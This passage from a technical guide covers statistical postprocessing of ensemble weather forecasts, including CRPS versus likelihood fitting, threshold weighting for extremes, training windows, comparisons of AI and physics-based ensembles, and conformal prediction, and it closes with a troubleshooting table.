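average of φ(e/σ) = 1/(2√π).

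Since φ is almost zero for any large error, an error of 10σ affects the CRPS fit hardly more than an error of 5σ, whereas in the likelihood fit it counts four times as much as the 5σ error.

The likelihood fit and the CRPS fit give the same σ in a large sample if the errors are normal. They differ when the tails are heavier than normal. For example, if 90% of the errors come from N(0, 1) and 10% from N(0, 3²), the likelihood fit gives σ = 1.34 and the CRPS fit gives σ = 1.12.

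| Nominal coverage | Actual, maximum likelihood | Actual, minimum CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 52% |
| 90% | 93% | 89% |
| 98% | 97% | 95% |

Maximum likelihood estimation widens the distribution to accommodate outliers, which makes it too wide in the middle. Minimum CRPS estimation fits the middle nearly correctly, but more observations fall in the tails than the distribution predicts.

Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, found this pattern in real temperature forecasts. They used the ECMWF ensemble at 11 stations in central Europe, with lead times of 6 to 96 hours and data from 2011 to 2016, and fitted each station and lead time separately. For the 24-hour forecast at an Alpine station, the likelihood and CRPS fits differed clearly when they used a normal distribution. The PIT histogram had a hump for the likelihood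 fit and extra peaks near both ends for the CRPS fit. With a Student's t distribution, the two fits nearly coincided and both histograms were almost flat.

Across all stations and lead times, Student's t had a better CRPS than the normal distribution in 80% of cases when fitted by minimum CRPS and in 86% when fitted by maximum likelihood. The logistic distribution achieved most of this improvement over the normal. At 18 hours, it was nearly perfectly calibrated when all stations were pooled, while the tails of Student's t were too heavy.

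The study also simulated 5,000 cases with logistic errors and repeated this 1,000 times. When the fitted model also assumed logistic errors, both methods recovered the true coefficients, and the maximum likelihood estimates varied slightly less between simulations.

A forecaster can test the choice of distribution by fitting the model with both maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS. If the results differ clearly in a large sample, the distribution is probably wrong, and changing it will help more than choosing between the two methods. If the results agree, maximum likelihood uses the data slightly better. Minimum CRPS is the safer default when there isn't time to check the tails at every station.

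### Training for extremes

Wind farm and airport operators may care mostly about high winds, but giving windy days more weight in the fit makes the loss improper. If days with observed wind speed y get weight w(y) and the true density is g(y), the forecast density with the best expected score is proportional to w(y)g(y). For example, if the true probability of a gale is 10% and gale days get five times the weight of other days, a forecast of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 36% has the best expected score.

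Wessel and colleagues fitted a postprocessing model to 48-hour forecasts from the Met Office's global ensemble at 124 stations in the United Kingdom, weighting each day's CRPS by a factor that rose with the observed wind speed. On days with winds above the 90th percentile, the CRPS was 26% better than with an ordinary fit. Over all days, however, the Brier score for exceeding that threshold was 18% worse, because the weighted model predicted high winds far too often.

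The weighted CRPS that Biegert and colleagues used to score extremes, also called the threshold-weighted CRPS, avoids this problem:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ from τ to ∞ of (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

The threshold-weighted CRPS for values above a threshold τ is the ordinary CRPS computed after moving all forecast probability below τ to τ and raising any observation below τ to τ. It includes days when the observation is below τ, so it penalizes false alarms. The total probability below τ affects the score, but how that probability is distributed does not.

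Wessel and colleagues fitted EMOS by minimising the twCRPS, with one set of coefficients for each of four clusters of stations. Compared with minimum CRPS estimation, this improved the twCRPS on new data by about 0.8% on average with τ at the 80th percentile and by 1.3% at the 90th. However, the ordinary CRPS got worse, by about 3.6% for the truncated normal distribution with τ at the 90th percentile. The gain in twCRPS also dropped off near the 99th percentile, so the method does not reliably improve forecasts of the very strongest winds.

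This trade-off exists because a truncated normal distribution has too few parameters to fit ordinary and extreme winds equally well. One compromise is to minimise CRPS + γ · twCRPS. With γ = 20, this kept nearly all of the gain and reduced the loss in CRPS from 3.6% to 1.6%. Another is to average the distribution functions of the two fits, which lets the forecaster change the balance later without refitting.

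Threshold weighting also needs a lot of data. In the same study, training on single stations with 21 months of forecasts brought little benefit, and consistent gains required pooling many stations. For most users, an improvement of about 1% won't justify the loss of skill elsewhere, and a distribution with a better tail is worth trying first.

### How far back to train

A sliding window uses the most recent n days and moves forward every day. It follows the seasons and needs no long archive. Short windows can work when many stations share their coefficients, as in the Washington study with its 40 days. When each station has its own model, the best window is much longer. Richardson and colleagues found these lengths on a subset of European stations:

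| Variable | Best window |
|---|---|
| 10-metre wind speed | 365 days |
| 2-metre temperature | 720 days |
| 24-hour rainfall | 1,816 days |
| Total cloud cover | 1,816 days |

Rain probably needs the longest record because many days are dry and teach the model little about heavy rain.

A window of a year or more mixes the seasons, so the regression needs another way to represent them. For temperature, Richardson and colleagues used departures from a smooth seasonal cycle. The alternative is to add terms to the equation:

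μ = a + bx̄ + c₁ sin(2πt/365.25) + c₂ cos(2πt/365.25),

where t is the day of the year. The two terms add up to a single yearly wave, and the fit determines its height and timing. The equation for σ can have its own pair. Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Remember the past*, compared such schemes for temperature in central Europe. Training on several years with seasonal terms gave better forecasts than a short sliding window, and this was typically true even when the ensemble system had changed in the meantime.

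Reforecasts apply the current model to many past years. In a test for winter 2013–14, Richardson and colleagues trained EMOS on ECMWF's weekly reforecasts, which covered 20 years but had only five members. The resulting temperature forecasts did not differ significantly in skill from those trained on the sliding window at any lead time, and combining the two training sets brought no significant improvement. Five members give a poor estimate of the spread, so larger reforecast ensembles may do better.

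A forecaster with several years of archived forecasts should therefore start by training on all of them and including seasonal terms in the model. A sliding window suits a new system with a short archive, and reforecasts are most valuable when the old forecasts no longer resemble the new ones.

### One station, a cluster or a region

A local model uses only one station's data and is usually best if the record is long enough. A regional model fits one set of coefficients to all stations. It can work with only a few weeks of data but averages over local differences, so it suits a small or uniform region much better than a continent.

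Clustering lies between the two. The forecaster describes each station by a list of numbers, such as quantiles of its observed winds and of its recent forecast errors. The k-means algorithm then groups stations with similar lists, which need not be neighbours, and the forecaster fits separate coefficients for each group. The four clusters in Wessel and colleagues' study roughly separated sheltered inland, exposed inland, coastal and exposed coastal sites.

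### After a model upgrade

A model upgrade, such as a move to a finer grid, can change the model's errors suddenly (Lang and colleagues). If a warm bias drops overnight from 2.0 to 1.0 °C, then twenty days later a correction based on the mean error over the past 60 days still subtracts 1.67 °C, and one based on the past 720 days subtracts 1.97 °C, instead of the correct 1.0 °C.

If there are no reforecasts to refit on, the forecaster can keep the old data and add a step term, a′D, to the equation for μ, where D is 0 before the upgrade and 1 after it. The old data still help estimate the slope and the seasonal terms, and the new data determine the step. If the daily errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 °C, the estimate of a′ has a standard error of about 2/√n °C after n days. Adding the term improves the forecasts on average once this standard error is smaller than the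 true step, which takes about 4 days for a step of 1 °C and 44 days for one of 0.3 °C. Real errors persist from day to day, so more days will be needed.

Postprocessing remains useful after the weather model is upgraded. Between 2004 and 2014 the raw ECMWF ensemble improved steadily, but the percentage by which EMOS lowered the CRPS for temperature showed no clear trend. For rain and cloud cover, however, Richardson and colleagues found periods in which postprocessing more often made the forecasts worse, possibly because of changes to the model.

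### Places without a station

A local model can't be fitted at a place without weather observations. Forecasters with a regional model can use its common coefficients there. With clusters, they have to assign the new place to a group without any observations from it. Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, solves this by clustering stations on their recent forecasts alone, since forecasts are available everywhere. The forecaster then assigns the new place to the most similar cluster and uses that cluster's coefficients. Neural networks can be applied to new places directly if their inputs include height and position.

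Lakatos tested these methods on 48-hour ECMWF forecasts for Germany, with 30% of the stations held out. Postprocessing beat the raw ensemble in most settings, but no method was best for both temperature and wind on every measure. Averaging EMOS and network temperature forecasts worked slightly better at the held-out stations when the weights depended on altitude.

Another option is to fit the regression at every grid point, using the analysis as the observation. This covers the whole map, but it can't correct the difference between a grid box and a point inside it.

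Forecasters can also adapt a model trained elsewhere to a new station as its readings arrive. *Improving machine learning-based weather forecast post-processing* (2020) applied this to temperature forecasts in China and reports a 36% improvement at a new site after one year of data.

### A complete case: wind at 9,246 stations

Kocsis and Baran, in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, had to choose the distribution, the loss and the training data with only a short archive. They compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS, with its AI ensemble, AIFS, from 1 July 2025, when the AI system became operational, to 30 November 2025. Each ensemble supplied 50 exchangeable members, with forecasts of 10-metre wind speed 1 to 15 days ahead.

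The EMOS models used a truncated normal distribution with squared coefficients and were fitted separately for each station and lead time by minimizing the CRPS. The training window was 60 days, which left 79 days for testing, starting on 13 September. With a 30-day window, the fits became unstable at lead times beyond 10 days.

Even with 60 days, some fits failed when the training data contained an extremely high wind speed, because the optimiser could return a hugely negative location and a very large scale. This can happen because, when μ = −M and M is large, the truncated normal density is close to that of an exponential distribution with mean σ²/M. So μ = −100 with σ² = 300 and μ = −1,000 with σ² = 3,000 give nearly the same distribution, and the score barely changes between them. But a small change in the coefficients or the ensemble can then have a large effect on the next forecast.

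Kocsis and Baran stopped this drift with a penalty. Whenever the absolute values of the four coefficients added up to more than 50, they added 0.1% of the sum of the squared coefficients to the total CRPS over the window. The penalty doesn't affect ordinary fits, where a coefficient might be −5, but a coefficient of −1,000 adds 1,000 to a total that would typically be well below 100.

Both raw ensembles had a worse CRPS than climatology, which here meant the station's 50 most recent observations. Those observations have the right local average and variability, while the raw ensembles were biased and far too narrow. After either correction, the forecasts were significantly better than climatology up to day 11.

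The comparison between the two weather models also changed. Quantile regression in the table is the alternative correction that the study tested.

| AI ensemble compared with physics-based ensemble | Day 1 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, raw | 4.6% worse | 3.7% worse |
| CRPS, after EMOS | 2.7% worse | 0.1% better |
| CRPS, after quantile regression | 2.8% worse | equal |
| Stations with a significant difference, raw | 64% | 53% |
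| Stations with a significant difference, after EMOS | 25% | 16% |

After EMOS, the physics-based forecasts were significantly better only up to day 4 and at day 15. Regression can therefore remove most of the AI system's disadvantage. At every lead time in the tropics, the corrected AI forecasts were significantly better at more stations than the physics-based ones were.

Kocsis and Baran used quantile regression to model the logarithm of wind speed at 50 probability levels, with smooth functions of the ensemble's 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles as predictors. They constrained the predicted quantiles not to cross and fitted the model separately to each of 100 clusters of stations. EMOS had the better CRPS up to day 7, but the difference was significant only for the first three or four days. Quantile regression had flatter rank histograms and better coverage at all lead times, and it was clearly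 better at the 5% quantile and, after day 7, at the 95% quantile.

Local training improved EMOS, but EMOS did worse than quantile regression in both tails, and its rank histograms were still somewhat U-shaped. The short training window may explain a little of this. Estimating two location coefficients from 60 independent days makes the standard deviation about 3% too small for new days, which would lower the coverage of a 96.1% interval to about 95.4%. The shape of the distribution is a more likely cause, because quantile regression did better with the same window. A heavier-tailed distribution would be the next thing to try.

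The study covers five months, and its test period is a single northern autumn. About four-fifths of the stations lie north of 20°N. The 60-day window was a compromise because the archive was short, whereas Richardson and colleagues found a full year best for wind. Grid spacing is about 9 kilometres for the IFS and 30 for the AIFS, so the raw gap partly reflects resolution, not just the use of AI. An earlier comparison by the AI system's developers, for February to September 2024, had favoured the AI ensemble in the northern extratropics and the tropics. ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026, so the exact percentages no longer describe the current models.

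### Record heat

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the ECMWF ensemble over land in 2022 and reached a more favourable result for AI. The two were WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, and WeatherNext2, which is based on FGN. Temperatures counted as records if they exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that grid cell, month and hour.

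The EMOS model used a normal distribution with seasonal terms in the mean. The researchers fitted it for each grid cell on forecasts from 2018 and 2019, first estimating the mean by least squares and then regressing the squared errors on S². The first two rows of the table show the improvement over the raw physics-based ensemble three days ahead, and the last row covers lead times from 12 to 120 hours.

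| | Raw physics-based | With EMOS | WeatherGen | WeatherNext2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Brier score for records | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Observed records per forecast record | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Records above every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

With EMOS, few records came as a complete surprise, partly because it forecast too many. The ratio of 0.72 means that its probabilities added up to 39% more records than occurred. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues suggest that the normal distribution's tail is too heavy for these events. The fitting method may also have contributed. Outliers have as much influence when squared errors are regressed as they do in maximum likelihood, and in the invented example above, the likelihood fit put 10% of the probability outside an interval when only 7% of the errors fell outside it. Fitting by minimum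 CRPS, or using a different distribution, would show which explanation is right.

The EMOS model was also at a disadvantage because its training data predated the test year by at least two years, and ECMWF had upgraded the ensemble in between. The table therefore compares uncorrected AI ensembles with a simple and somewhat outdated EMOS model. It can't show how corrected AI forecasts would compare with the best corrected physics-based ones.

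The results also depended on the data used to verify the forecasts. The main results used ECMWF's operational analysis, on which the AI models had been fine-tuned. Against the ERA5 reconstruction, the ranking for records varied with the score and the time of day. Against readings from 5,778 stations, the AI models again did better. WeatherNext2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the raw physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. The AI models' lead over the raw ensemble is therefore convincing for heat in 2022. It doesn't contradict the wind study, which tested a different AI model, variable and year.

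### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adjusts a forecast interval until it has the right coverage, without assuming a distribution. In the version Asch and colleagues describe, the forecaster widens the ensemble's 90% interval by c at each end. The value of c rises by 0.9η after each observation outside the interval and falls by 0.1η after each one inside, where η is a small step size. One miss offsets nine hits, so the long-run share of misses approaches 10% as long as the variable is bounded. For a five-day forecast, each update comes five days late, which slows the method but doesn't affect the long-run guarantee.

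They applied a closely related version to temperature and rain forecasts from GenCast, AIFS and the partly physics-based NeuralGCM for 2022 to 2024. Coverage almost exactly matched the target at every level. EMOS generally improved coverage too, but less consistently.

However, the EMOS baseline was weak because each fit relied on only about ten start dates. The fits used the last 30 days of forecasts, with two AIFS forecasts a week and one NeuralGCM forecast every three days. For rain, Asch and colleagues also pooled each grid point's data with those of its eight neighbours, but neighbouring points add little independent information. They acknowledge that a more carefully tuned EMOS might do better.

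Correct average coverage is also a limited achievement, because climatology has it too. The conformal correction left the CRPS almost unchanged. It adjusts only the width of each interval, so it can't correct a bias, and its coverage guarantee doesn't extend to subsets such as hot days. On days above the 95th percentile, coverage improved but remained too low, especially for rain. The method is most useful as a final step after a regression. EMOS can correct the centre and make the width depend on the ensemble spread, and the conformal update can then remove any remaining error in average coverage.

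### Symptoms, causes and remedies

The table assumes that the forecaster has checked the model on new data, separately by season, station and lead time.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive probability for negative wind speeds | Normal distribution for a positive variable | Truncate at zero, or model the square root |
| No probability for a completely dry day | Continuous distribution for rain | Censor at zero and add the fraction of dry members |
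| W-shaped PIT histogram, with a hump in the middle and peaks at both ends | Tails too light | Logistic or Student's t distribution |
| M-shaped PIT histogram, with too few cases at both ends and in the middle | Tails too heavy | Logistic instead of Student's t, or normal instead of logistic |
| Minimum CRPS and maximum likelihood give clearly different widths | Wrong distribution, or too few cases | Change the distribution first, then compare again |
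| Coefficients jump from day to day | Window too short for the number of coefficients | Longer window, seasonal terms or pooled stations |
| Huge negative location with a huge scale | Extreme value in a short training set | Penalty on large coefficients, or more data |
| Spread coefficient stuck at exactly zero | Search started at zero, or the spread is uninformative | Restart from a non-zero value and compare scores |
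| Good calibration in training, intervals too narrow on new days | Overfitting | Fewer coefficients or more cases |
| Bias that changes sign with the season | Fixed coefficients over a long period | Seasonal terms or a shorter window |
| Sudden bias at all stations from one date | Weather model upgrade | Refit on reforecasts, or add a step term |
| Bias at coastal or valley stations only | Regional coefficients | Local or clustered fits |
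| Excellent scores on stormy days, too many storms forecast | Loss weighted by the observed outcome | Threshold-weighted CRPS, mixed with the ordinary CRPS |
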